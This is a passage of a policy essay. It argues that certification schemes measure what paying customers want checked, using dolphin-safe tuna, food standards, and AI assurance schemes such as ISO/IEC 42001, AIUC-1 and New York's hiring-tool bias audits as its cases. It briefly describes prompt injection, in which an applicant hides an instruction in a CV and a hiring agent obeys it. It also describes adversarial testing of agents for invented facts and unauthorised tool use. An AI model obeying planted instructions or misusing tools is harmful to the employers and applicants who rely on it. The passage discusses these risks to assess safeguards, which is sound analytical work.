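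The remaining explanation is that schemes check whatever is easy to check. An inspector can read a farm's spray records in an afternoon but can't easily tell whether the soil is improving. FSC had monitored wildlife poorly, which may be why it relied for years on a fixed percentage of forest. Wages don't fit this explanation, because a payroll is about as easy to read as a spray record, yet the organic standard doesn't cover it. The clearest evidence against the explanation comes from dolphin-safe tuna, whose label leaves out a harm that trusted observers already count for another purpose.

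### How dolphin-safe tuna works

In the eastern tropical Pacific, large yellowfin tuna swim with dolphins. Boats catch the tuna with a purse seine, a net up to two kilometres long that the crew draws closed at the bottom. *A History of the Tuna-Dolphin Problem* (Ballance, Gerrodette and colleagues, 2021) describes how crews look for dolphins and seabirds, chase the dolphins with speedboats, and surround them along with the tuna beneath. They then reverse the boat, which pulls the far edge of the net under water so that the dolphins can escape over it. Many dolphins drowned in the fishery's early years, with an estimated peak of 550,000 in 1961.

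Crews can also set the net around a school of tuna swimming on its own, or around a log or purpose-built raft, since tuna gather under floating objects.

In the late 1980s, national television showed Sam LaBudde's video of dolphins dying in tuna nets, and campaigners called for a boycott of canned tuna. The three largest canners in the US market announced a dolphin-safe policy in April 1990. Congress then passed the Dolphin Protection Consumer Information Act, which set the terms for the label. A boat's catch qualified only if the crew hadn't used dolphins to find or trap tuna at any point in the trip and an onboard observer confirmed it.

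Under the 1990 rule, tuna from a boat that worked only around logs was dolphin-safe even if the boat drowned several turtles, while tuna from a boat that set its net around dolphins once was not, even if it released every dolphin alive.

### What else came up in the net

*An ecological view of the tuna–dolphin problem* (Hall, 1998) reports that sets on logs usually produced tens to hundreds of times as much bycatch, meaning unwanted animals, as sets on dolphins. Crews threw back 20–25% of the tuna they caught in log sets, mostly because it was small, but less than 1% in dolphin sets. The difference probably arises because slow animals can't keep up with a school of dolphins, especially during a chase, whereas a drifting log has a whole community of animals living around it.

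The Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission (IATTC), through which governments manage the fishery, publishes totals by method. The figures below come from IATTC's *Ecosystem considerations* and cover large purse-seine boats from 1995 to 2025. Olive ridleys are the turtles these boats encounter most often.

| | Sets on dolphins | Sets on free-swimming schools | Sets on floating objects |
|---|---|---|---|
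| Dolphins killed | 38,980 | 112 | 34 |
| Olive ridley turtles caught or encountered | 3,842 | 3,953 | 13,149 |
| Olive ridley turtles killed | 104 | 158 | 533 |

These are totals, so they depend on how often crews used each method as well as on how harmful each set was. Silky sharks follow the same pattern as turtles, with large boats catching an average of 551 tonnes a year, mostly around floating objects. But ray catches were highest in sets on free-swimming schools and lowest around floating objects, so no method is best for every species.

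Hall concluded that fishing on dolphins did less damage to the region's biodiversity than the alternatives. By his estimate, dolphin deaths had fallen from about 133,000 in 1986 to 2,600 in 1996, less than 0.1% of each population and well below the rate at which dolphins could replace themselves. But the fishery may do harm beyond the deaths in the net. Ballance and colleagues report that it had cut one stock of spotted dolphins to 19% of its original size, and that surveys in 1998–2000 didn't find the recovery scientists expected. Repeated chases may separate mothers from calves or reduce breeding, although nobody has proved this.

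It's also unclear how much the label changed where boats fished. As crews cut back on dolphin sets, their catch shifted towards skipjack and smaller yellowfin. FAO links the wider concern about bycatch to the rapid growth of fishing on purpose-built rafts, but that growth may have had other causes, such as the rafts' convenience. Many crews didn't switch, and in 2018 sets on dolphins still supplied about 61% of the yellowfin that purse-seine boats caught in the eastern Pacific.

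### Why the label stayed with dolphins

Boats already carried observers who could count turtles. A 1988 amendment to US law put observers on the whole American fleet. According to IATTC's *Ecosystem considerations* (2025), an international agreement has required an observer on every trip by a large purse-seine boat since 1993, when the commission's bycatch records start. Observers covered 46% of sets that year and nearly all of them from 2009. They record the species, the number of animals and what happened to them.

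Ease of measurement could explain the 1990 definition, because the commission hadn't yet started collecting figures on other species, but it can't explain why the label still had no limit on turtles or sharks years later, when observers on the same boats were counting both. Harm to dolphins had also become easy to measure partly because people cared about dolphins, which is why the observers were there.

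Measurement is a better explanation for other kinds of boat. Longliners, which trail baited hooks on long lines, have to carry observers for only 5% of their fishing, and IATTC's scientists say that is too little to estimate bycatch reliably. FAO cites studies in which longliners took more than 90% of the sharks caught as bycatch.

In *Can Eco-Labels Tune a Market?*, Teisl, Roe and Hicks (2002) tested whether shoppers responded to the label, using monthly checkout data from 3,000 American supermarkets between April 1988 and December 1995. They estimated how households divided their spending between canned tuna, luncheon meat, other canned seafood and canned red meat, controlling for prices, advertising, news coverage and the season. Tuna's share was falling, and the broadcast of the video pushed it down further. The label slowed the decline, and by December 1995 tuna's share was roughly 1%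 higher than it would have been without the label.

That effect is small and built up over many months, which may be why two earlier studies with shorter data found none. Nearly every tin carried the label after 1990, so Teisl and colleagues could only compare tuna before and after, and something else that changed at about the same time might account for part of the gain. The label seems to have helped canners more by keeping customers from switching to luncheon meat than by letting them charge more.

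Customer demand therefore fits the tuna case well, but so do two other explanations. Campaigners chose dolphins as their subject, and the Marine Mammal Protection Act of 1972 had already given dolphins a legal status that it didn't give sharks or turtles. The order of events supports the customer explanation, since the canners announced their policy before Congress defined the label. Showing a video about turtles to the same audience and then collecting sales data would be a much better test.

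According to *An account of the dolphin-safe tuna issue in the UK* (Brown, 2005), nearly all canned tuna in Britain carries a dolphin-safe label, but almost all of it is skipjack, which has nothing to do with the dolphin deaths in the eastern Pacific. Brown thinks the scheme may have been more a marketing ploy by the big processors than a response to consumer pressure. The processors had to change little about how they bought fish, so even a slight preference among shoppers made the label worthwhile.

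Lobbying may explain why the American definition lasted. In the opinion piece *'Dolphin Safe' Labels On Canned Tuna Are A Fraud*, Watson (2015) argues that the law protects a handful of major brands and makes responsibly caught tuna harder to buy. The big canners had adopted the policy themselves, so a law that held their competitors to it would have suited them. Lobbying doesn't explain why the canners chose to focus on dolphins.

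In the label's defence, the observer programmes it relied on, and later rules, widened what people recorded. IATTC has reported on species other than tuna since 2003, and a treaty that took effect in 2010 directs it to protect them. It now has rules on handling turtles and a list of 18 shark species of special interest. Some smaller boats, which don't normally need an observer, have taken one on to get dolphin-safe certification. Those observers also record sharks, so shoppers who cared only about dolphins helped pay for some of the shark counting.

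But governments did most of the widening, through the commission, and shoppers still can't learn anything about sharks from a tin's dolphin-safe label. The focus on net deaths also limited monitoring of the dolphin populations. Ballance and colleagues report that paying for observers left too little money for population surveys, and that scientists had made no new estimates of the populations' size since 2006. The fishery can report that 942 dolphins died in its large boats' nets in 2025, but it is much harder to say whether the populations have recovered.

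### What 170 food schemes say they cover

Five schemes and one tuna example are a small sample. The International Trade Centre, an agency of the UN and the World Trade Organization, runs a database of standards called Standards Map. In *Understanding the Impact of Consumer-Oriented Assurance Schemes*, Deconinck and Hobeika (2023) analysed the 170 food and farming schemes listed there in 2019. The right-hand half of the table breaks down the 160 schemes with environmental requirements.

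| Category, out of 170 schemes | Number | Environmental topic, out of 160 schemes | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 160 | Inputs, such as pesticides | 146 |
| Management | 155 | Waste | 141 |
| Social | 148 | Water | 139 |
| Ethics | 139 | Biodiversity | 131 |
| Quality | 125 | Soil | 128 |
| | | Energy | 104 |
| | | Forests | 85 |
| | | Climate and carbon | 79 |
| | | Livestock | 59 |

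At first glance, these figures count against the customer explanation. About 87% of the schemes cover social matters, although shoppers rarely see the workers. Of the schemes with environmental requirements, 87% cover water, which mostly matters to people downstream. More than half of the 170 schemes have requirements in all five categories, and only four cover just one.

The counts are generous, however, because schemes fill in their own entries and count as covering a subject if they have a single requirement on it, even an optional one. A separate comparison of major schemes in the same paper lists "social justice" as the social focus of organic farming standards worldwide, although the American standard has no rule on wages. Deconinck and Hobeika warn that the database isn't necessarily representative. It usually lacks figures on how widely producers use each scheme, so the counts give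 tiny and huge schemes equal weight.

Their breakdown of Red Tractor, a British food label, shows that a simple count can miss which requirements a farm must meet to be certified. Its fruit and vegetable standard has 102 requirements, 12 of them on working conditions, so workers count as covered, just as pesticides do. But a farm that fails any of 24 "deal-breaker" requirements can't get the certificate, and none of those concerns working conditions. Eleven are environmental, eight concern quality, three ethics and two management.

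The rare categories are harder to interpret. Livestock comes last mainly because most of the schemes don't deal with animals. Fewer than half of the environmental schemes address climate. This could be because a farm's emissions are hard to measure or because shoppers get no direct benefit from cutting them, and both explanations fit equally well. It would help to see whether more schemes add carbon as measuring it gets cheaper, or only where buyers start to ask for it.

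Hardly any schemes cover what happens after production. Two-thirds of those with environmental requirements apply them on the farm or at sea, 37% in manufacturing, 8% to how people use the product and 4% to its disposal. Customers' tastes probably have little to do with this, because it is the farm that applies for certification and a farmer has little control over where a yoghurt pot ends up.

### Harms that got in without paying customers

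Schemes have sometimes covered a harm that few customers were paying to prevent. In each case, someone could bypass the participation condition.

FSC's members decided by vote which harms its standard would cover. Few people who buy printer paper have asked for rules on international labour conventions or the consent of indigenous peoples. Those rules are in FSC's principles because unions and indigenous groups had a say, and the three chambers make them hard to remove. Companies still have to pay to comply, though, and some left over the intact-forest rule.

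Bonsucro, a sugarcane standard, has extra requirements for biofuel that come from the EU's renewable energy directive, according to Deconinck and Hobeika. Drivers didn't ask for them. The 2023 rule on organic hens also came from law, but it's a weaker example of a requirement customers didn't ask for, because many shoppers thought they were already paying for outdoor access.

Bad publicity over the SOAS study, which British aid had funded, led Fairtrade to extend its checks to smaller farms despite objections from many members. A scandal works partly through customers, since it threatens to make the label worth less, so this case contradicts the customer explanation less than the FSC case does. It also suggests that customers may react to a harm they would never have asked a scheme to measure.

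Public purchasing probably helped LEED add compulsory assessments of harm to neighbours and supply-chain workers in version 5, because owners who need a LEED level by law can't easily leave. The evidence is circumstantial. USGBC's members also voted for the new version and the assessments cost owners little, so LEED might have added them anyway.

Donors can also pay for a label directly, as they do for the Real Organic Project. Many of its farms already grew their crops in soil, so it's hard to know how much soil the donations have protected.

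## Certificates for AI systems and what business customers pay to have checked

Companies that buy AI tools have started to ask for certificates, much as they do when they buy cloud software. Of two certificates on sale in 2026, ISO/IEC 42001 certifies how an organisation manages its AI, while AIUC-1 certifies a single AI agent, meaning software that uses an AI model to take actions such as sending emails, updating records or writing code. The buyers are mostly businesses, so if customers decide what gets measured, both certificates should concentrate on harm to businesses, and AIUC-1 largely does. Both also include some harms to outsiders, but a company can mostly meet those requirements by producing a document.

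### A certificate for managing AI

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. According to the think tank CEPA, a certified company has to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond when something goes wrong. As under ISO 27001, the company sets its own scope and decides how much risk to accept. The 38 controls it has to consider, fewer than under ISO 27001, cover subjects such as staff responsibilities, training data, testing, information for users and relations with suppliers, but none sets a maximum error rate.

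Unlike ISO 27001, the standard requires a company to assess how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and society, as well as the company itself. Suppose a firm called Pennant sells an agent that reads job applications for employers and rejects most of them. To get its certificate, Pennant has to consider what happens to people the agent wrongly rejects, even though they aren't its customers and never chose to deal with the agent. But Pennant decides how much harm is acceptable and what to do about it. It could record that the agent probably turns away some good candidates, judge the number acceptable and sell the agent unchanged.

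A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set requirements for the certifiers since 2025. In January 2026 the British accreditation body UKAS accredited the British Standards Institution as the first certifier under its ISO/IEC 42001 scheme. Accreditation should help to exclude certifiers whose auditors don't understand AI, but it doesn't change what ISO/IEC 42001 requires of Pennant.

CEPA lists Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among the companies with certificates, and says those held by AWS, Google and Microsoft cover parts of their AI operations. The first certificate AWS announced, in November 2024, covered four services: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. This is useful to a customer who builds software on Bedrock, which provides access to AI models. The certificate did not cover any AI that Amazon used to manage its own warehouse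 workers.

CEPA points out that, even within its scope, the certificate doesn't guarantee that OpenAI's ChatGPT will give accurate answers or that nobody can misuse Anthropic's Claude. It gives "nervous corporate customers" evidence that an outside auditor has examined how the company manages AI. Some suppliers clearly think customers want this evidence. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, used to mention only a SOC 2 report on its security page. According to ConductAtlas (2026), it had added ISO 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 by late August 2026 and offered the certificates on request.

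### A certificate for one agent

AIUC-1 belongs to a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Its co-founder and chief executive, Rune Kvist, was the first commercial hire at Anthropic. In Cosmos Institute's *What Will You Build For*, Kvist describes the company's work as underwriting the most advanced AI systems through insurance and standards.

KPMG (2026) reports that AIUC developed the standard with the law firm Orrick, the research non-profit MITRE and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. A consortium of more than 250 security leaders from large American companies also helps shape it. Their departments can often approve or block the purchase of an AI agent, so AIUC has in effect asked its customers' customers what they want checked.

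AIUC described who does the checking in its *Response to Consultation*, sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system. External auditors with AIUC-1 accreditation examine the vendor's controls. AIUC runs the recurring technical tests itself, reviews all the material and issues the certificate. Schellman was the first authorised auditor, according to Fieldguide (2026), a software company with a certified agent. The accounting firm Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation in November.

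AIUC writes the list of harms, tests for them and decides who passes. The Marine Stewardship Council writes the fishing standard but leaves certifiers to score the fisheries. AIUC disclosed its commercial interest to the Financial Stability Board and warned that relying on a few assurance providers can create "correlated false confidence".

### The 51 requirements

The 15 July 2026 release of the standard, which AIUC attached to its response, contains 51 requirements in six domains. AIUC describes five of the requirements as optional: human review of high-risk outputs, monitoring of risk categories, a way for users to intervene, a quality management system, and transparency documents. What the agent can do, how the vendor built it and where it operates determine which of the others an auditor will examine. Under each requirement, the standard divides the expected measures into "shoulds" and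 "mays".

The table groups requirements by who would be harmed first if the vendor ignored them. The last column lists general procedures, such as keeping logs, that can help with whatever harms the vendor has identified.

| Domain | Requirements | Described as optional | Vendor or purchaser | Purchaser's customers and other users | Outsiders | General procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
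| Security | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety | 12 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Reliability | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Accountability | 15 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Society | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **51** | **5** | **23** | **10** | **3** | **15** |

Some requirements could be classified differently. Insecure code hurts the company that asked for it, but it can also hurt people who later use the software. Labels on AI-generated pictures help anybody who comes across them. Still, 33 of the 36 requirements with an obvious victim mainly protect the vendor, the purchaser or the people who use the agent, and reclassifying a few wouldn't change the pattern. Schellman's guide, which the Cloud Security Alliance published, describes the subjects as "core enterprise risk domains", which seems about right.

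Six requirements, none of them in the Society domain, call for outside experts to test the agent at least every three months. The testers try to trick the agent and check it for harmful statements, answers outside its intended subject, invented facts, unauthorised use of tools, and any other high-risk outputs in the vendor's own list of risks. This is an advantage over a certificate for management procedures, because the testers see what the agent does. But the requirements set no maximum failure rate, so AIUC has to judge whether the results are good enough.

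Copyright infringement is the one harm to outsiders that appears elsewhere. An agent may copy the work of an author who has no connection with the vendor or the purchaser. The only measure listed as a "should" is to document the protections that the developer of the underlying AI model provides, such as an indemnity, which is a promise to cover somebody else's legal losses. An indemnity protects the vendor if the author sues, but it does much less for an author who never finds out about the copying.

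AIUC revises the standard about once a quarter. The January 2026 version had 49 requirements, according to LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*. Since then AIUC appears to have added two that matter especially for coding agents, one on leaks of passwords and other secrets, including leaks into generated code, and one on common security flaws in that code. The certified companies that KPMG names include Cursor and Lovable, which both sell tools that write software. The additions cover risks that those companies' customers care about, as the customer explanation predicts.

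### People the agent judges

The table below shows what would happen if Pennant sought AIUC-1 certification for its hiring agent.

| What could go wrong | Who loses | What AIUC-1 requires |
|---|---|---|
| An applicant hides an instruction in a CV, and the agent obeys it and recommends them | The employer | Safeguards and quarterly outside tests |
| The agent invents a qualification | The employer and better-qualified applicants | Safeguards and quarterly outside tests |
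| The agent looks up salary records it shouldn't see | The employer and its staff | Safeguards and quarterly outside tests |
| The agent sends an applicant an offensive message | The applicant, and the employer's reputation | Safeguards and quarterly outside tests |
| The agent rejects good applicants from one ethnic group more often than others | The rejected applicants | Monitoring for discriminatory patterns is a "may" |
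| A rejected applicant can't find out why or appeal | The applicant | Nothing specific |

The employer is well protected against a dishonest applicant. An honest applicant has much less protection against the agent.

The discrimination row needs a qualification, because the standard lists bias among the harmful outputs that outside testers have to look for. But its example of a suitable benchmark is ToxiGen, a collection of hateful and harmless statements about minority groups. An agent could avoid every hateful statement and still make biased rejections. A tester might decide that "bias" includes those rejections, and Pennant could add them to its own list of risks. AIUC-1 also requires vendors to document which AI laws apply to them and how they'll comply, which indirectly helps applicants where the law already forbids discrimination. But the standard doesn't require Pennant to compare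 rejection rates between groups.

AIUC knows about these harms. It suggested to the Financial Stability Board that banks' evidence on high-risk uses of AI might include, where relevant, tests of fairness, explainability, contestability (whether a person can challenge a decision) and redress (whether somebody corrects a wrong one). AIUC-1 has no requirement on contestability or redress.

The standard omits several other harms. A sales agent that sends a million unwanted messages within its authorised limits breaks no rule about unauthorised actions. The standard also has no requirements about the workers an agent replaces or the electricity it uses. Some of these omissions are reasonable, since an auditor who examines one agent can't say much about its effect on employment across an industry. That reason doesn't justify omitting harm to the rejected applicants, because the auditor is examining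 the system that processes their applications.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have designed an assessment that does start with a wider group. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) ask assessors to examine the role of "impacted communities" in an AI system, as well as the roles of its leaders, designers, developers, deployers and users. The assessor interviews these groups, scores the system against a list of good practices, and recommends improvements. The researchers tried the method on two real systems, a tool that tags documents for a large private company and one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts, and found early evidence that the method was usable and could identify problems specific to each system.

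Two trials can't show whether the method makes AI systems safer, but they suggest that including affected people is practical. The housing tool is the more informative case because the families who need help with housing don't buy it, and a public agency has more reason than most buyers to care whether the software treats them fairly. Kim and colleagues offer the method as a blueprint rather than a label for sale, so it hasn't had to attract paying vendors.

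### What KPMG had tested

In August 2026, KPMG's American firm became the first of the four largest accounting firms to get an AIUC-1 certificate. The certified agent, aIQ Capture, went through more than 900 technical tests covering invented facts, conversations about high-risk subjects, unsuitable content and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions for the agent in text it reads. KPMG's announcement does not include a pass rate.

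According to CFO Dive, aIQ Capture interviews KPMG's own professionals by voice and turns what they know into material that colleagues can use in client work. KPMG has good reasons to worry about an agent that garbles expert advice or repeats confidential details, and the tests fit those worries. The people being interviewed might also worry that the firm will need them less once it has collected their expertise, which none of the six domains covers.

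The certificate covers only one of the AI tools KPMG uses, aIQ Capture. A client who hears that KPMG is the first large accounting firm with AIUC-1 could easily assume it covers more. KPMG's Aisha Tahirkheli told CFO Dive that the certificate was "evidence of rigor" but didn't eliminate risk.

KPMG also said it would join the consortium that helps shape the standard. AIUC will get advice from a company that has been through the process, and KPMG will have some influence over what future applicants must do. Fairtrade's smallholders had similar influence and objected when the organisation proposed to check how they treated their workers. KPMG may instead favour stricter rules, since a firm that sells audits could gain from a longer list of requirements.

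### Why catastrophic misuse is on the list

The two requirements in the Society domain deal with people who misuse an agent, either for cyberattacks or to cause catastrophic harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Most victims would have no connection with the vendor or the purchaser, so it would be surprising to find either requirement in the standard if vendors got certified only for what customers wanted checked.

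The wording of the requirements makes this less surprising. A vendor has to "implement or document" guardrails, and the only evidence it "should" supply for each requirement is test results from the developer of the underlying AI model. If Pennant built its hiring agent on a model from Anthropic or Google, it could meet both requirements by filing the developer's test results. Monitoring for users who seem to be planning an attack, and blocking them, is optional. Like the written pay policy in the orchard example, these requirements cost the vendor almost nothing, so it hardly matters whether buyers will pay for them.

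The low cost explains why the requirements remain, but not who wanted them in the first place. Kvist, a founder who came from a company that talks a great deal about catastrophic risk, might well have insisted on the subject. AIUC may also have carried it over from government frameworks. KPMG lists the EU's AI Act and the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST among the documents behind AIUC-1, and NIST's 2024 guide to generative AI names help with these weapons as a risk. Purchasers might also want reassurance, because nobody wants to explain why their company's chatbot helped a terrorist, but that is as much a reason to have a good answer ready as to pay for testing.

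It makes sense for a small vendor to rely on the model developer to test whether a model could help somebody make a pathogen. This testing takes specialists and dangerous information, and it would be unreasonable to expect every maker of a hiring agent to repeat it. Ease of measurement therefore explains part of the difference between this domain and the others.

But AIUC itself told the Financial Stability Board that assessing the underlying model alone can't establish whether a company properly controls the system built on it. It also said that changing a model's safety settings or training it further should prompt a new assessment. A vendor that retrains a model could weaken the guardrails the developer tested, and the developer's results would no longer describe the vendor's system. AIUC could require new misuse tests only from vendors that alter the model. Most vendors would pay nothing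 extra, so few would have a reason to leave.

AIUC revises its standard often, so future releases could help test these explanations. If a release makes monitoring for catastrophic misuse a "should" and vendors keep their certification, then cost wasn't what kept the requirement weak. If many vendors leave instead, the customer explanation would look stronger.

### What insurers will pay for

AIUC sells both insurance and certificates for AI agents. Neely (2026) reports in *AIUC $40m* that the company has raised $40 million on the premise that businesses hold back from using AI because they don't trust it, and that a $20 coding agent can cause $200 million of damage. Neely argues that insurance prices will discipline companies faster than any written framework.

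TRUSTe collected its fee whether or not a website deserved its privacy seal, whereas an insurer that certifies a careless vendor may have to pay for the damage. This gives the insurer a reason to be strict, but the reason is weaker if it covers less of the loss. If AIUC sets the tests and another insurer pays the claims, AIUC has less to lose from being lenient.

Soupel (2026), in *How AI Risks Can Affect Accounting Firms' E&O Insurance*, reports that commercial insurers increasingly consider how a business uses AI when they set its premium and terms. (E&O, or errors and omissions, insurance covers professionals against claims over their mistakes.) Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has also offered them optional clauses that exclude injury and damage arising from generative AI from general liability policies. These policies normally pay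 when a business injures somebody else, so a business whose policy includes the clauses has to pay such claims itself or buy special cover. This helps companies like AIUC find customers, but it also removes the general insurer's financial reason to ask how the business's AI affects outsiders.

An insurer's interest in a harm depends on the claims it expects to pay:

*expected cost to the insurer = chance of the event × the lower of (claims people successfully make, policy limit)*

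Suppose Pennant buys a policy with a limit of $10 million. The figures below are invented.

| Event | Chance in a year | Total harm | Successful claims | Expected harm per year | Expected cost to the insurer per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent leaks an employer's data | 1% | $2 million | $2 million | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| The agent wrongly rejects 10,000 applicants, who lose $500 each | 10% | $5 million | $50,000, because one in 100 claims | $500,000 | $5,000 |
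| The agent helps somebody cause a disaster | 1 in a million | $10 billion | Far above the limit | $10,000 | $10 |

The wrongful rejections cause 25 times as much expected harm as the leak but cost the insurer a quarter as much, because most of the applicants never learn what happened. The insurer would rather pay for a leak test. If one applicant in ten could claim, the rejections would cost it $50,000 a year, and it would probably want to see the rejection rates.

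If the disaster happens, the insurer pays at most $10 million however many people die, so it has almost no reason to pay for extra checks. Insurance therefore doesn't explain well why catastrophic misuse is on AIUC's list. Insurance does fit the standard's plans for when an agent fails, which cover security breaches, outputs that harm customers and invented facts that cost customers money. The standard lists insurers among the parties a vendor might call for help.

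### Selling AIUC-1 with SOC 2

In October 2026 the AICPA, the accountants' institute behind SOC 2, announced a joint certification with AIUC. It combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of "business risk" from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026).

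A joint SOC 2 and AIUC-1 certificate could extend what auditors check in at least one useful way. Few companies add the optional privacy category to their SOC 2 reports, but AIUC-1 requires vendors to prevent leaks of personal data through an agent's outputs and logs. A vendor that buys the joint certificate would have to address such leaks even if it left privacy out of its SOC 2 report. Handling requests from the people whose data an agent uses, such as requests for deletion, is still optional.

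The partnership also makes AIUC-1 easier to sell, because many software companies already buy SOC 2 reports. Each control that two certificates share lowers the cost of getting the second, and Sensiba, which earns money from these audits, tells companies with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that they have a head start because some of the controls overlap.

Wider adoption of AIUC-1 would benefit purchasers who face the harms it already covers, but it might make the missing harms harder to add. A bank that asks suppliers for "a certified agent" would reward them for meeting AIUC-1's current list, much as a supermarket that pays extra for any certified apple rewards a label that covers only pesticides. The bank would give vendors a reason to measure rejection rates by ethnic group if it asked for those rates. The security leaders in AIUC's consortium are well placed to make that request, although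 it would more naturally come from their colleagues in personnel or legal departments.

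## AI audits whose scope is set by law or agreement

In 2021 New York City's council passed Local Law 144, which forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Testing therefore doesn't depend on buyers of hiring software asking for rejection rates by ethnic group. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool in advance. The city started enforcing the law in July 2023.

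AIUC-1 makes monitoring an agent for discriminatory patterns optional. The council required a similar check to protect people who neither buy the software nor pay for the audit. But the council and the city's consumer agency, which wrote the detailed rules, kept the check narrow.

### New York's ratio

For each group of applicants, the auditor works out the selection rate, meaning the share whom the tool puts through to the next stage. The auditor then calculates:

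*impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the group selected most often*

Suppose Pennant's agent assesses 2,000 applicants, all of them either white or Black.

| Group | Assessed | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,000 | 240 | 24% | 0.80 |
| White applicants | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Black applicants | 1,000 | 240 | 24% | 0.80 |
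| White men | 500 | 150 | 30% | 1.00 |
| White women | 500 | 150 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 500 | 150 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 500 | 90 | 18% | 0.60 |

Federal guidelines from 1978 treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Women overall and Black applicants overall just reach 0.8, but Black women fall far below it. The city's rules require auditors to check combinations of sex and ethnicity, so the published summary would show this. If a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

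The law sets no pass mark, though, so the employer could publish the 0.60 and keep using the agent, as long as it didn't break other discrimination laws.

Sex, race and ethnicity are the only characteristics the auditor has to examine. The auditor doesn't have to check whether the agent marks applicants down for being 58, or for a long gap in employment after an illness. The auditor may also leave out of the ratios any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, such as 30 Native American applicants among 2,000. The ratios exclude people who don't state their sex or ethnicity too, although the employer has to publish how many there were.

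Ease of measurement probably explains some of this. Large American employers already report the sex and ethnicity of their staff to the federal government, and the city borrowed those categories. Employers mostly can't ask applicants about disabilities before offering them a job. Leaving out age is harder to explain, since employers can often estimate it from a CV.

The ratio also does not measure whether the agent chooses well. An agent that picked applicants by lottery would score close to 1 for every large group while rejecting many of the best candidates.

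### Who decides that an audit is needed

The employer or the tool's vendor hires and pays the auditor. The auditor can't have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't have a financial interest in either company.

The employer also judges whether its tool falls under the law. The rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer whose recruiters look at every recommendation may decide that it needs no audit. Applicants for ISO 27001 certification similarly define what their certification covers.

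For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues sent student investigators to the websites of 391 employers soon after enforcement began. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because some don't use such tools and others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs.

The New York State Comptroller's office reported on enforcement in December 2025. The city's agency had received only two complaints in two years, but three-quarters of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made to the city helpline never reached the agency. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

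Fines can reach $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts separately. An employer that ignored the law for a year could owe more than $500,000 if the city found out. The city rarely does, so an employer with a poor ratio may think it safer to publish nothing than to publish results that a rejected applicant's lawyer could use as evidence.

### Connecticut's five verifiers

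Connecticut's legislators named a wider range of harms than New York's council did, but left the detail to the verifiers. Section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), passed as House Bill 5222, creates a pilot programme for "independent verification organizations", private bodies that assess AI models. The programme is voluntary for developers. The section takes effect in October 2027, and the pilot ends in March 2031.

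The verifiers will assess models against best practices for preventing "personal injury, property damage, data privacy harms and other harms". Fathom, a group that welcomed the legislation, described this as checking products against safety standards set by the state, which overstates the state's role. The Department of Consumer Protection will approve at most five verifiers, but each applicant proposes its own list of harms. For each risk, the applicant must also propose an acceptable level, a measurable indicator, a target and a way of checking models over time.

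For example, one verifier might list dangerous medical advice and allow two dangerous answers per 10,000 test questions. Another might list only leaks of personal data. The department could approve both, and a developer could choose between them. Discrimination in hiring would fit under "other harms", but a verifier could leave it out unless the department insisted.

Connecticut legislators may have considered a different approach in an earlier bill. The Connecticut General Assembly (2026) summarised that bill as having verifiers check compliance with the state's AI and data privacy laws, which would have tied what they checked to what legislators had already regulated. The Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026) calls the replacement bill "substantially similar", so the earlier summary may just have been loosely worded.

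There is a reasonable case for leaving the list of harms open. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that there is little agreement on which AI risks matter most, and that it is very hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. A fixed list written in 2026 could be out of date before the pilot begins. Five verifiers with different lists would at least show which harms can be measured, though competition for developers might push them towards lists that developers like.

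A developer that passes can show the verification in court, but only when a private party sues over personal injury or property damage and the harm falls within the verifier's approved scope. It can't use the verification against the attorney general or a state agency. It loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or ignored a required correction.

A River Safe sticker may impress shoppers about the whole farm, but a Connecticut verification helps a developer only with the harms it covers. A verification that covers dangerous medical advice is no help to a developer whose model has caused a factory fire. Developers who worry about lawsuits therefore have some reason to prefer a verifier that examines many ways of injuring people and damaging property.

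That reasoning doesn't extend to privacy, even though legislators named it as one of the three harms. People whose data leaked would usually sue over something other than injury or property damage, so the developer couldn't present its verification in court. A rejected applicant's discrimination claim would probably fall outside the rule too. Developers may still want a privacy check to reassure business customers, but few companies chose the privacy category in their SOC 2 reports.

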